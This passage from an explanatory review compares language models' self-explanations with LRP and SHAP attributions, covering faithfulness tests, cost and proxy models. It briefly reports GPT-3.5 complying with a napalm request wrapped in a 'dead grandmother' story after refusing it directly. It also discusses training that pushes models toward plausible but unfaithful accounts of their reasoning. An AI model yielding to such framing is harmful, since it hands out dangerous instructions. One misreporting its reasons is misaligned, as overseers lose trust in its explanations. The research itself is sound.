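| English film reviews | 0.53–0.60 for three models, 0.32–0.35 for Mixtral | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
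| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.06–0.16 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.15–0.27 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.15–0.37 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.24–0.44 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | not included | 0.12–0.24 |

On the film reviews, most models in the 2024 version had F1 scores against the pooled highlights at least as high as those between demographic groups of annotators. The sentences are short and reviewers wrote them to express an opinion, so a few obvious words convey it. The words that both people and models picked most often include "funny", "bad", "best" and "compelling".

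Evidence of abuse in news articles may be implicit. Agreement was higher for overtime and violence, where words like "hours" and "sexual" clearly indicate the abuse, than for abuse of vulnerability, where both people and models mostly picked general words such as "workers" and "labour".

A model's kappa can be low partly because the human annotators disagree among themselves. On the climate claims, the three annotators reached an average kappa of only 0.36, so Gemma's 0.24 is closer to the human level than it looks. Human disagreement explains less of the low forced-labour scores. Two annotators who both read 100 of the articles had a rationale agreement of 0.73, measured as the number of words both marked divided by the number either marked.

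In the 2024 version, LRP's agreement with people was around zero in Danish and Italian and on the forced-labour articles. On English reviews it was at best slight, and the two Llama models had a kappa a little above 0.13 on one of the two sets. The latest version gives no kappa for LRP and evaluates it only by masking words, so the claim that self-explanations are more plausible than LRP depends on results from the older models.

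### How LRP assigns credit

LRP starts from the raw score that the model gives to its chosen answer and passes that amount back through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the basic rule, the relevance R of unit j is

R(j) = Σ over k of [ a(j) w(j,k) / Σ over i of a(i) w(i,k) ] × R(k)

where a(j) is the activation of unit j, w(j,k) is the weight connecting it to unit k in the next layer, and i runs over all the units that feed into k. If a unit has relevance 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2. If they contributed 3 and −1, they receive 0.9 and −0.3. The total stays the same at each step, and what arrives at the input is a score for every token.

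LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is, so it needs far less computation than SHAP. But it uses the weights and activations of every layer, so it is not model-agnostic, and a customer of a commercial chatbot cannot run it. The analyst also has to choose how to handle a language model's attention and normalization steps, which the basic rule does not cover. Brandl and Eberle used a different attention rule for Mistral than for the other models because it did better on a faithfulness test. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, left LRP out because they knew of no implementation that dealt properly with residual connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged.

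### Why LRP's words differ from people's

Annotators could highlight only part of the model's input. The rest includes the task instruction, the question, the answer options and invisible formatting tokens, and LRP distributes relevance over the whole input. In the 2024 version, Brandl and Eberle found that the most relevant tokens were usually in the task instruction, for example in the definition of a forced-labour indicator. In the latest version, the most relevant tokens were often structural, such as the marker that opens every input.

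Crediting the question is not necessarily a mistake, since the model would not have answered it without seeing it. Annotators and the self-explaining model were asked only for the parts of the text that supported the label, whereas LRP was not restricted in this way.

One remedy is to score each token by how much it favors "positive" over "negative", so that credit for tokens supporting both answers equally should cancel. Brandl and Eberle tried such contrastive scores and found no important change in plausibility or faithfulness. Credit to the instructions can therefore be only part of the reason.

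Another reason for the difference in agreement is that people mark whole phrases. In the forced-labour articles, common function words such as "the" and "of" made up between 34% and 39% of the tokens in the human rationales that Brandl and Eberle analysed. The share was nearly the same for self-explanations, but only 12% to 25% for LRP, which picked isolated tokens, many of them names, dates, web addresses and source labels such as "Reuters". An annotator who highlights "forced to work for twelve hours" also marks "to" and "for", and an explanation that omits them loses agreement on each.

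### The cap on the number of words

Agreement with human highlights depends on how many words a model selects as well as which ones. When Brandl and Eberle first asked models for the evidence in a film review, the models returned about 80% of the tokens, while people had marked about 30%. The researchers then added a limit to the prompt, equal to the number of words people had marked in that sentence. The models sometimes exceeded the limit, but their lists shrank to about the same length as the human ones.

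Suppose a review has 20 words and people marked 6 of them. A list of 16 words that includes all 6 matches their marking on 10 of the 20 words, for a kappa of 0.19, which is slight agreement. A list capped at 6 words that includes only 4 of theirs matches on 16 of the 20, for a kappa of 0.52, which is moderate agreement, even though it misses two of the words people marked.

The cap is a reasonable way to make the lists comparable, and the researchers treated LRP similarly, taking exactly as many of its top tokens as people had marked. But every explanation therefore relied partly on the human annotations it was compared with. An ordinary user wouldn't know what number to put in the prompt, and might get a list that covers most of the review. Brandl and Eberle set no cap for the forced-labour articles, so the length of the lists may explain some of the drop in kappa between the two tasks.

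Presentation also affects how closely attribution scores match human highlights. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (2026), Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues compared human highlights with maps of a model's attention. Sorting the continuous scores into a few levels made the maps look more like human explanations without changing the model's predictions.

### Masking the words that people chose

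To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the chosen words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the 2024 version, human rationales, self-explanations and LRP had similar effects, and their order varied by task and model.

Masking the words that human annotators had marked affected the models about as much as masking the models' own choices, even though the annotators had never seen these models and had marked the words for other purposes. A person who understands film reviews can evidently find words that matter to a model without knowing anything about the model. A self-explanation could therefore do equally well on this test if the model named the words that a reader would name.

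The latest version reports a clearer advantage for self-explanations. The test masks words one after another and tracks the gap in probability between the correct answer and the alternative. Masking the words the models chose shrank this gap fastest, especially within the first 5% to 10% of tokens, and worked at least as well as masking the words humans chose. LRP usually produced a weaker fall, though it beat a simpler gradient-based method.

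That advantage over LRP comes partly from the set-up. A self-explanation lists words in no particular order, so Brandl and Eberle ordered them with a greedy search, which at each step masks the listed word that lowers the gap most. The self-explanation with the steepest curve had been sorted this way, while LRP's words were masked in the order of its own ranking. When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-explanation's words in random order, the fall was much less pronounced. The comparison with people is fairer, because the human words went through the same search.

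On the forced-labour articles, the gap sometimes fell and then partly recovered as more words were removed. Brandl and Eberle suggest that these articles contain conflicting evidence, so that removing one influential phrase changes the meaning of the rest.

### Plausible but not fully faithful

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' self-explanations largely correlated with human judgement but did not fully and accurately follow the models' decision process. The researchers describe a model's list of important words as its "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

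In their earlier study, from 2024, three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters had to classify 200 official food recalls by type of hazard and judge the sentiment of 200 excerpts from film reviews. In one excerpt, the writer says there are hints the film could be a blast, then adds "Alas, these are only hints." Llama 3 labelled the excerpt negative and named that last sentence as the most important phrase. As in Brandl and Eberle's study, the prompt asked for as many phrases as people had marked.

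Randl and colleagues converted every explanation into token scores and correlated these with the words people highlighted and with the scores from three methods that use the model's gradients or attention weights. They then masked tokens a fifth at a time, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. If an explanation is faithful, the label should change early in the first case and late in the second.

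The two groups agree on plausibility but make different claims about faithfulness. Brandl and Eberle find that self-explanations are at least as good as explanations from LRP and from people. Randl and colleagues find that self-explanations don't completely describe the decision process. Both can be true if LRP and the gradient methods are also mediocre, and in the 2024 study the methods computed from the model's internals were no more faithful than the self-explanations.

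Correlation with internal methods is weaker evidence than the masking results, because the gradient or attention scores may themselves be wrong. In Brandl and Eberle's 2024 data, self-explanations and LRP barely overlapped, yet they did about equally well when the researchers masked the words each had selected. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern with ChatGPT.

The main disagreement is over what to conclude. Brandl and Eberle ended the 2024 version of their paper by calling self-explanations good explanations for text classification. In the latest version, they describe their results as an initial step towards establishing how reliable self-explanations are, which fits both sets of evidence better.

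Randl and colleagues put more trust in counterfactual explanations, provided they are checked, because many of the edited texts did not change the model's answer. They suggest generating several candidates at a high temperature, which makes the output more varied, and keeping one that does change the answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.5, five attempts give a 97% chance. Each attempt needs one call to write the edit and another to check it, so five attempts take ten calls. On average the method was 16 times faster than SHAP.

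The check makes these explanations reliable in a way that a word list is not, because the analyst has seen the answer change. It also makes the method more like attribution, since the analyst re-runs the model on altered inputs and the model proposes which alterations to try.

### Ten models of different sizes

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* examines whether self-explanations improve as models grow, using ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a text, edited it so that the label should change, and labelled the edited version. The two tasks were labelling film reviews and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

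The flip rate here is the share of edits that changed the model's label. Human alignment is the share of edited words that people had marked as evidence. If a model changes four words and people had marked two of them, the edit scores 0.5.

| Task and model family | Flip rate, smallest model | Flip rate, largest model | Alignment, smallest model | Alignment, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 0.042 | 0.893 | 0.334 | 0.500 |
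| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 0.124 | 0.873 | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| Inference, Llama 3 | 0.198 | 0.885 | 0.257 | 0.505 |
| Inference, Qwen 2.5 | 0.514 | 0.936 | 0.341 | 0.498 |

With each doubling in model size, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points and alignment by about 3. The edits stayed close to the original texts, so the larger models were not simply rewriting more.

Larger models may know more about their own reasons, but a simpler explanation also fits the data. They may just be better at writing a clearly positive review and at recognizing one, which requires no self-knowledge. A useful control would be to give one model's edits to a different model of similar ability. If the edits flipped the second model's label just as often, they would reflect general knowledge of film reviews. The alignment scores also need a control, because without a figure for random edits it is hard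 to say whether 0.3 is better than chance.

The study also compared three prompts and found that more plausible explanations were sometimes less faithful. One prompt had the model first list the words behind its label and then edit only those words. Of the three, this prompt produced the closest alignment with the words people highlighted in 15 of 20 settings. The study concludes that it makes explanations look more human but reduces their faithfulness.

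The full results only partly support that conclusion. Averaged over all 20 settings, the flip rate was 0.63 with the word list and 0.62 with the plain prompt. It was highest, at 0.65, when the model made the edit in the same conversation as its original answer. The conclusion does hold on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. On film reviews, the word list raised the 32-billion-parameter model's alignment from 0.43 to 0.60 and lowered its flip rate from 0.92 to 0.82. But the largest Llama model improved on both measures.

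### Training for plausibility

Agarwal and colleagues argue that this kind of divergence results from how companies train language models. A model first learns from human writing, so its explanations resemble human ones by default. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of replies that people rate highly. The raters, who cannot see inside the model, reward coherent explanations. Researchers also mostly evaluate explanations by how they appear to people.

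These premises show that training does not reward faithfulness, but another step is needed to show that it reduces faithfulness. Suppose a model has a strange reason for an answer and could state either that reason or a conventional one. Raters will prefer the conventional one, so training will push the model towards stating it. When the model's actual reason is conventional, the same pressure does no harm and may even help. Training therefore reduces faithfulness in the cases where the model's reasons are odd, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

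The evidence for this last step is weak. Agarwal and colleagues show that GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words, but complied when the user wrapped the same request in a story about a dead grandmother. They infer that "napalm" had not caused the refusal. But a word can cause a refusal in one prompt and be outweighed by something else in another, just as "bad" can decide the label of one review but not the next. Flip rates and alignment also grew together in the ten models, which counts against a general trade-off, though it doesn't rule one out for a model of fixed size.

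They do not think every explanation has to be faithful. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than by a true account of how the model produced the number, which it may have memorized. But a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know how the model actually reached it.

### Right for a reason no person would give

Their invented medical example shows what agreement with people can and cannot establish. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy, and its explanation lists the white blood cell count and the serotonin level as the basis for the prediction. The model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit. Suppose also that this clinic calls patients back sooner when a doctor already suspects epilepsy. The number of days then does predict the diagnosis there, and the model is usually right.

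Suppose the record has ten fields, and a neurologist marks the blood count and the serotonin level as relevant. The model's explanation lists the same two, so kappa is 1. Hiding both fields leaves the predicted risk at 0.90, while hiding the date of the last visit lowers it to 0.40. A second model that does use the blood count and serotonin level could give the same prediction and explanation. Its kappa would also be 1, but hiding those two fields would change its prediction.

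Kappa cannot distinguish the two models because it compares only the neurologist's list with the explanation's, regardless of how either model reached its answer. Restricting the comparison to correct answers, as Brandl and Eberle did, would not help, because both models are right. The first model's failure would appear only when it was used at a clinic with a different appointment system.

Agreement is better evidence when there is independent reason to think that the model uses the same words people do, as there is with film reviews. Several of the models labelled new reviews correctly 98% of the time, which is hard to do without using words that express an opinion, and masking the words that people marked changed the models' answers. But the accuracy and the masking already support the inference that the models use those words, and the agreement adds little. These reviews may also have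 been in the training data, possibly with explanations attached.

The forced-labour articles give a model more odd cues to rely on. LRP picked out tokens including "Reuters", "CNN" and the names of photographers. These may be artefacts of the method, or the models may have learned that some outlets report on forced labour more than others. If a model did use an outlet's name, a faithful explanation would have to include it, which would lower the explanation's agreement with the annotators.

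## SHAP on loan and bankruptcy data: what it found and what it cost

Tables are in some ways easier to test than text, because a loan application has a couple of dozen named fields and an analyst can change one without breaking a sentence. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) computed SHAP values for four language models on financial tables and compared them with each model's own account of the effect each field would have. The two matched for 25% to 57% of fields on average, depending on the model and the prompt, while random answers would match for 33%.

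That result is only weak evidence against self-explanations, because the models were answering a general question about each field rather than explaining a decision they had made. The study is more informative about how much computation SHAP needs, since explaining one loan took about 440 model calls.

### Four models and three tables

The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small models with public weights. Each received a list of field names and values and wrote down a probability for the outcome. The prompts contained no past cases to learn from. There were three tasks:

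- **Bankruptcy:** 7,027 Polish companies, of which 3.9% went bankrupt within a year. The 20 fields are financial ratios, such as net profit divided by inventory.
- **Loan repayment:** 79,206 loan applications, of which 80.3% ended in full repayment. The table has 21 fields, 12 of them numeric.
- **Licence expiry:** 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong, of whom 2.1% did not renew their licence within the next month. Seven of the 15 fields describe how long people had worked somewhere, and the others include gender, nationality and the size of the company.

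AlMarri and colleagues computed SHAP values for 250 rows of each table. In a separate prompt, they described the task, named one field and asked whether its impact on the classification would be positive, neutral or negative. In another version of the prompt, they also asked for a brief rationale.

SHAP gives each field a number for every row, while the model gave one word per field. To compare them, the researchers calculated the correlation between each field's values and its SHAP values. They labelled the field positive if the correlation was above 0.1, negative if it was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. For example, profit is labelled negative if its SHAP values tend to be lower in companies with higher profits, which means that higher profit lowers the model's estimate of bankruptcy risk. They compared only numeric fields, which left 47 per model.

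### Agreement close to chance

| Model | Average agreement, no rationale | Average agreement, with rationale | Fields matched out of 47, no rationale | Fields matched out of 47, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 23 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 11 | 14 |

Choosing among the three words at random would match about 16 of the 47 fields, give or take 3, and only Gemma clearly did better.

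Asking for a rationale raised agreement from 69 to 78 matches out of 188 over all models and tasks, an increase that could be due to chance. AlMarri and colleagues call the improvement moderate but consistent, though it is consistent only in the averages. Among the 12 combinations of model and task, agreement rose in seven, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Mistral, for example, went from 3 to 7 matches out of 12 on loans, but from 7 to 4 out of 20 on bankruptcy.

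The 33% baseline also assumes that a guesser uses the three words equally often. If SHAP labelled most fields negative, a model that always answered "negative" would beat 33% even though its answers didn't depend on how it used each field. AlMarri and colleagues recommend that future studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this.

Their best evidence is that mismatches also occurred among the three most important fields for each model and task, where the SHAP values are largest and noise should matter least. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral both labelled the field that most influenced their estimates as having a positive impact, but its SHAP values fell steeply as the field's value rose.

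### A question about no particular decision

The models answered the question about a field without seeing a company or loan and had no earlier estimate to explain, so they were predicting how the field would affect a task. Similarly, a loan officer who says that income generally counts in an applicant's favour has not misreported the reasons for yesterday's refusal, even if income played no part in it.

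The prompt's wording may also have misled the models. It defined bankruptcy as the "positive class", then asked whether a field's impact would be "positive". It did not define a positive impact as one where a higher value of the field raises the probability of bankruptcy. A model could reasonably call profit positive because profit is good for a company, and the comparison would then count its answer as wrong.

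The two readings are equivalent on loans, because the positive class is full repayment and anything good for the applicant makes repayment more likely. Agreement was highest on loans, at 42% without a rationale and 52% with one, compared with 34% and 36% on bankruptcy. The tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. Asking whether a higher value would raise or lower the estimated probability would remove the ambiguity.

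A more direct test would be to show the model one application, record its estimate, and ask which fields raised or lowered it. The analyst could then compare the answer with the SHAP values for that application.

### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together along a straight line, regardless of how large the movements are. Suppose a field takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with SHAP values of 0.2, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2. The field changes the model's estimate considerably, but the correlation is 0, so its label is neutral. If the SHAP values were instead −0.0002, −0.0001, 0, 0.0001 and 0.0002, the correlation would be 1 and the label positive, although the field has almost no effect. A model could sensibly call the second field neutral, but the comparison would count that answer as wrong.

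Sampling error could change the labels of fields near the thresholds. With 250 rows, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.06, so a field whose true correlation is 0.1 could easily get either label. The SHAP values are also estimates, based on only four random orders of the fields, and they depend on what replaces a missing field. AlMarri and colleagues filled gaps with values from five representative rows, which can produce odd combinations, such as a $35,000 loan with the monthly instalment of a much smaller one. They acknowledge that choosing different rows could change the attributions.

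### Weak classifiers and suggestive names

The models were not good at the tasks. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one. Random estimates score 0.5. Gemma averaged 0.64, Mistral 0.61, Qwen 0.55 and Llama 0.53. On licence expiry, Llama and Qwen scored 0.44 and 0.43, worse than random.

A poor classifier can still explain itself accurately, because SHAP describes what moves a model's estimates whether or not they are right. But a poor classifier may barely respond to many of the fields, or respond erratically, and then those fields have no stable direction of effect for it to report. Llama had the lowest ROC-AUC but the second-highest agreement with SHAP, so agreement did not consistently rise with accuracy.

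AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models answered from "lexical priors", meaning associations with words such as "cash", "profit" or "liabilities" in a field's name, while SHAP captured relationships specific to the dataset. They are almost certainly right about the models' answers, because the models had only the field's name and the task description to work from. Their claim about SHAP is doubtful. The models had seen no past outcomes from these datasets, so their probability estimates also had to come from what they already knew about the names. SHAP measured how each model used that knowledge, not the relationships in the data.

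The mismatch may instead arise because the model associates a feature's name with the right effect but doesn't use its value correctly. For example, a model can associate profit with a lower risk of bankruptcy and still misinterpret a profit ratio of 0.04 when it is given alongside nineteen other ratios.

The researchers propose replacing the names with neutral codes such as f1 and f2. This would show how much the names matter, but a model with no past cases and no names would have nothing to base an estimate on. Swapping two names might reveal more. If the labels "net profit" and "total costs" were swapped, and both the SHAP values and the stated effects moved with the labels, then the estimates and the explanations would have the same source.

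AlMarri and colleagues also compared the language models' SHAP values with those of LightGBM, a program that learns a large set of small decision trees from past cases. The two kinds of model ranked the fields very differently, with average rank correlations of 0.04 on bankruptcy, 0.15 on loans and −0.19 on licences. This shows that the language models use the fields differently from a model trained on the data, but not whether they describe their own use of the fields correctly.

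### The companion study of credit risk

In a closer study of loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), the same group compared Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with LightGBM on about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. LightGBM had a ROC-AUC of 0.73, against 0.67 for Gemma, 0.65 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, lower than LightGBM alone.

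The reported comparison covers only two fields for three models, and self-explanations agreed with SHAP in five of the six cases, although according to the abstract they often fail to align. In all three models' self-explanations, a higher ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely. The SHAP values agreed except for Gemma, where high ratios raised the estimate. For the lender's sub-grade, which runs from A1 (safest) to G5 (riskiest), the self-explanations and SHAP values agreed for every model.

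AlMarri and colleagues did ask the models to explain individual estimates, in the same reply as the probability. Those explanations concern actual decisions, so they are the ones to compare with SHAP, but the researchers report no systematic comparison of the two.

The results also show why two models' SHAP values can differ when both models use the same information. Sub-grade contains grade, since every A1 loan has grade A, so a model can rely on either feature, and their ranking depends on which one it uses. In LightGBM, sub-grade had an average importance of 0.062 and grade 0.013, while in Gemma sub-grade had 0.046 and grade 0.079. A higher interest rate also raised the estimated chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. Most people would expect a higher rate to lower the chance, though LightGBM may have learned something about interest rates among loans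 of the same grade.

Together, the two studies show that asking a small model from 2024 a general question about a field is an unreliable way to learn how the model will use that field. They do not show that models misreport their reasons for particular decisions. Their results also may not apply to current models, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-explanations from 18 frontier models helped predict the models' behaviour.

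### 440 calls for one loan

AlMarri and colleagues used permutation SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by averaging over a few random orders of the features. In each order, the analyst starts with every field missing and restores them one at a time. The approximate number of model calls is

calls ≈ K × T × (M + 1) × B

K is the number of cases to explain, T is the number of random orders in which fields are added, and M is the number of fields. Adding the fields one at a time gives M + 1 sets of fields to test, including the empty set. B is the number of background rows that supply values for missing fields, and the model runs once with each row. One loan with 21 fields, four orders and five background rows therefore takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls.

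For Kernel SHAP, AlMarri and colleagues estimate

calls ≈ K × B × M²

or 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls per loan, about five times as many. Permutation SHAP grows in proportion to the number of fields and Kernel SHAP with its square, so the gap widens for larger tables. With 100 fields and the same settings, the formulas give 2,020 and 50,000 calls.

The figure of 440 calls may be too low. The researchers chose T by dividing a budget of 200 altered inputs by 2M, assuming that the software uses about 2M altered inputs per order, but the cost formula allows for only M + 1. If the software does use 2M, one loan takes 4 × 42 × 5 = 840 calls, and the saving over Kernel SHAP is about 2.6-fold.

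Even at 440 calls each, explaining 250 loans takes 110,000 calls, more than classifying all 79,206 applications once. AlMarri and colleagues multiply this by three tables and four models to get a total of 1.32 million calls, but this applies the loan figure to every table. The bankruptcy table has 20 fields and the licence table has 15, so the formula gives 420 and 320 calls per case, which brings the total to 1.18 million.

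Getting the stated effects took 376 calls, with one question per numeric field, in two versions, for four models. SHAP needed more than 3,000 times as many, but this ratio exaggerates the difference because the stated effects are general and do not vary from one loan to the next. If a model instead explained each loan in a separate reply, the ratio would be 440 to 1.

### Explaining a costly model through a cheaper one

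An analyst can save money by running the altered inputs through a cheaper model, called a proxy, and using its attributions to explain the expensive one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, tested this with 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. They used 1,000 altered inputs per explanation, so explaining GPT-4o's outputs for 50 long prompts without a proxy would take 50,000 calls and cost more than $100.

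They measured an explanation's fidelity by how often its linear formula correctly predicted the expensive model's answers on altered inputs. Two checks decide whether to use a proxy:

1. For each task, the analyst explains up to 50 cases with both models. The proxy passes if a statistical test shows that its fidelity is at least 90% of the fidelity that the expensive model's own attributions reach. If those predict 90% of the answers, the proxy's must predict at least 81%.
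2. For each new case, the analyst uses the proxy only if both models give the same answer. If they disagree, the analyst runs the full attribution on the expensive model.

With these checks, the proxies kept over 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost. That is close to the best case, which was for GPT-4o. The saving depends on how often the models disagree, because each disagreement is charged at full price. If they disagree on 10% of cases, even a free proxy can cut the bill by at most a factor of ten. With LIME and paid proxies, GPT-4o's costs fell by an average factor of 8.7 on film reviews but only 3.4 on exam questions. For the much cheaper GPT-4o Mini, the factors were 2.5 and 1.8.

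The proxy's quality also varied by task. The table shows how often LIME explanations from different sizes of Qwen 2.5 predicted GPT-4o's answers.

| Proxy | Film reviews | Chemistry questions | Chemistry questions where both models gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 26% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 81% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen 3B | 86% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen 7B | 89% | 59% | 73% |
| Qwen 14B | 86% | 65% | 74% |

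On film reviews, the 7B model did as well as any proxy. On chemistry, checking for agreement helped a lot, but small models remained poor proxies. Liu and colleagues expect the match to weaken on tasks that need complex reasoning, where their method would fall back on the expensive model more often.

The 26% for Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, raises a question about the measure, because film reviews have only two labels and reversing every prediction from its explanations would give 74%. The same reversal would give 87% for GPT-4o Mini, equal to the result for Qwen 7B. The Qwen 0.5B explanations also predicted that model's own answers 99% of the time, which suggests that the model gave nearly every fragment the same label. So an explanation that always predicts one label can have high fidelity here while containing almost no information about individual words.

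Practical tests provide better evidence that the proxies identify what matters. Liu and colleagues treated each worked example in a long prompt as a feature and removed the least important ones until GPT-4o's performance fell below 90% of its original level. On chemistry questions, they could remove 49% of the examples using GPT-4o's own attributions, 41% using proxy attributions and 29% choosing at random. In another test, they planted misleading examples in a prompt, then removed the examples with negative attribution scores. GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews recovered to 94.0% with the proxy's attributions and 94.2% with its own, compared with 87.1% with random removal.

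A proxy model is less suitable for checking a self-explanation. If GPT-4o's stated reasons differ from attributions computed on Qwen, GPT-4o may have misreported its reasons, or the two models may have reasoned differently. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of teaching quality, has the same problem because it compares a large model's ranking of sentences in classroom transcripts with SHAP values from smaller language models. It applies the same deletion tests to the ranking and the SHAP values, which is more informative than measuring agreement alone.

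### Long documents

Proxies can fail completely on long documents. In *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), largely the same group asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. They computed LIME scores for every word, using 1,000 altered copies with the expensive model or 10,000 with the proxy. Removing the 100 highest-scoring words had no effect on the answer in either case. LIME must estimate 6,000 coefficients for a 6,000-word contract, and 1,000 copies are too few to determine them.

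Their solution is to use the proxy only to narrow the search. It scores paragraphs, then the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs, until a small part of the document is left. The model being explained then runs on copies of the document with words removed only from that part. On contracts, removing the top 10 words lowered GPT-4o's probability for its answer by 0.22, and removing the top 100 lowered it by 0.75. When GPT-4o also did the narrowing, the drops were 0.21 and 0.76, so the proxy narrowed the search about as well as GPT-4o did. Later work on database records uses a self-explanation to narrow the search.

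The final scores come from the expensive model, so they describe its behaviour, not the proxy's. The proxy can still cause an error by discarding a passage that mattered only to the expensive model, because the second stage never tests discarded passages.

### Sentences and surrogate models

Scoring sentences instead of words reduces M in the formula for model calls. For a 400-word text, permutation SHAP with four orders takes 4 × 401 = 1,604 calls if the analyst deletes the left-out words, which requires no background rows. If the text has 20 sentences, scoring them takes 4 × 21 = 84 calls. The analyst learns which sentence mattered but not which word in it, and a sentence with one strong argument for the answer and one against may score close to zero.

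Longer outputs also require more attribution scores. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out that a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. Attributing a six-token reply to an eight-token question produces 48 scores. A loan decision avoids this problem because the output is a single number or label, but an analyst who wants to explain a whole paragraph has to choose which part to explain.

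Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, generate explanations without calling the large language model. They first collect its replies to many prompts and train a small surrogate model to tell real pairs of prompt and reply from mismatched ones. They then use the surrogate to guide the training of another small network, which picks out the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen sentence in the reply. The whole system has about 181 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. This approach moves computation from each explanation to the initial training, which is worthwhile only for someone who needs many explanations of the same model.

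A surrogate of this kind learns which sentences tend to go together in a model's prompts and replies, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. In one comparison on GPT-4o Mini's answers to users' questions, the surrogate's top-ranked sentence was among GPT-4o Mini's own top-ranked sentences 64% of the time. They could agree because both pick sentences on the same topic as the reply. Someone still has to remove a sentence and run the expensive model again to find out whether that sentence influenced the reply.

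### When providers hide token probabilities

All these methods work best when the analyst can see the probability of each possible answer. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude give no token probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini give only those of the most likely tokens. Without these probabilities, an attribution method can detect a change only when the answer itself changes.

Suppose a model approves a loan with a probability of 0.92. Removing the income field lowers the probability by 0.37, to 0.55, and then removing employment length as well lowers it by only another 0.10, to 0.45. To an analyst who sees only the answers ("approve", "approve" and "refuse"), removing income appears to have no effect and removing employment length appears decisive.

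If the model answers with some randomness, the analyst can recover the missing detail by running each input many times and counting the approvals. With 100 runs and a true approval probability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03, but one loan would take 44,000 calls instead of 440.

AlMarri and colleagues had the models write a probability instead. This works with any provider, but it has the same problem with rounded numbers as the ChatGPT experiment. They ran open models on their own computers, so they could have read the token probabilities directly.

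Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, score how much each field affects the predictions of an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained to predict income and heart disease from tables. They add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes" and "yes", and delete whole fields instead of filling them with other values. For each of up to 800 subsets of fields, they measure how close the model's probabilities stay to those for the full row. A field's score is the average closeness for subsets that include it, minus the average for subsets that do not. Deleting the highest-scoring fields first lowered the model's confidence faster than deleting fields at random or in the order given by a tree-based model. The scores measure only the size of a field's effect, so they do not show whether the field raised or lowered an estimate, which is what AlMarri and colleagues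 asked their models.

When a model's probabilities are hidden, users can still ask it to explain its answer, but the explanation is harder to check because a removal test will miss any effect too small to change the answer.

### Falling prices

Cheaper model calls lower the cost of SHAP and self-explanations by the same factor. Liu and colleagues list GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If a loan prompt has 300 tokens and the estimate has 15, one call costs $0.0009, and the 440 calls SHAP needs for each loan cost about $0.40. A self-explanation of 60 tokens in the same reply as the estimate adds $0.0006. Explaining 100,000 loans would cost about $39,600 with SHAP and $60 with self-explanations.

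If both prices fell to a tenth, SHAP would cost $3,960 and asking the model for an explanation would cost $6. Some lenders that could not justify SHAP before might then be able to, but it would still cost 660 times as much as asking. That ratio changes only if the number or length of the calls changes, or if a provider prices the two kinds of call differently, such as by discounting prompts that begin with the same text. The savings from a proxy are less stable because they depend on the price gap between two models, and they shrink if the expensive model's price falls faster.

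## Explaining matches between database records: reliability against cost

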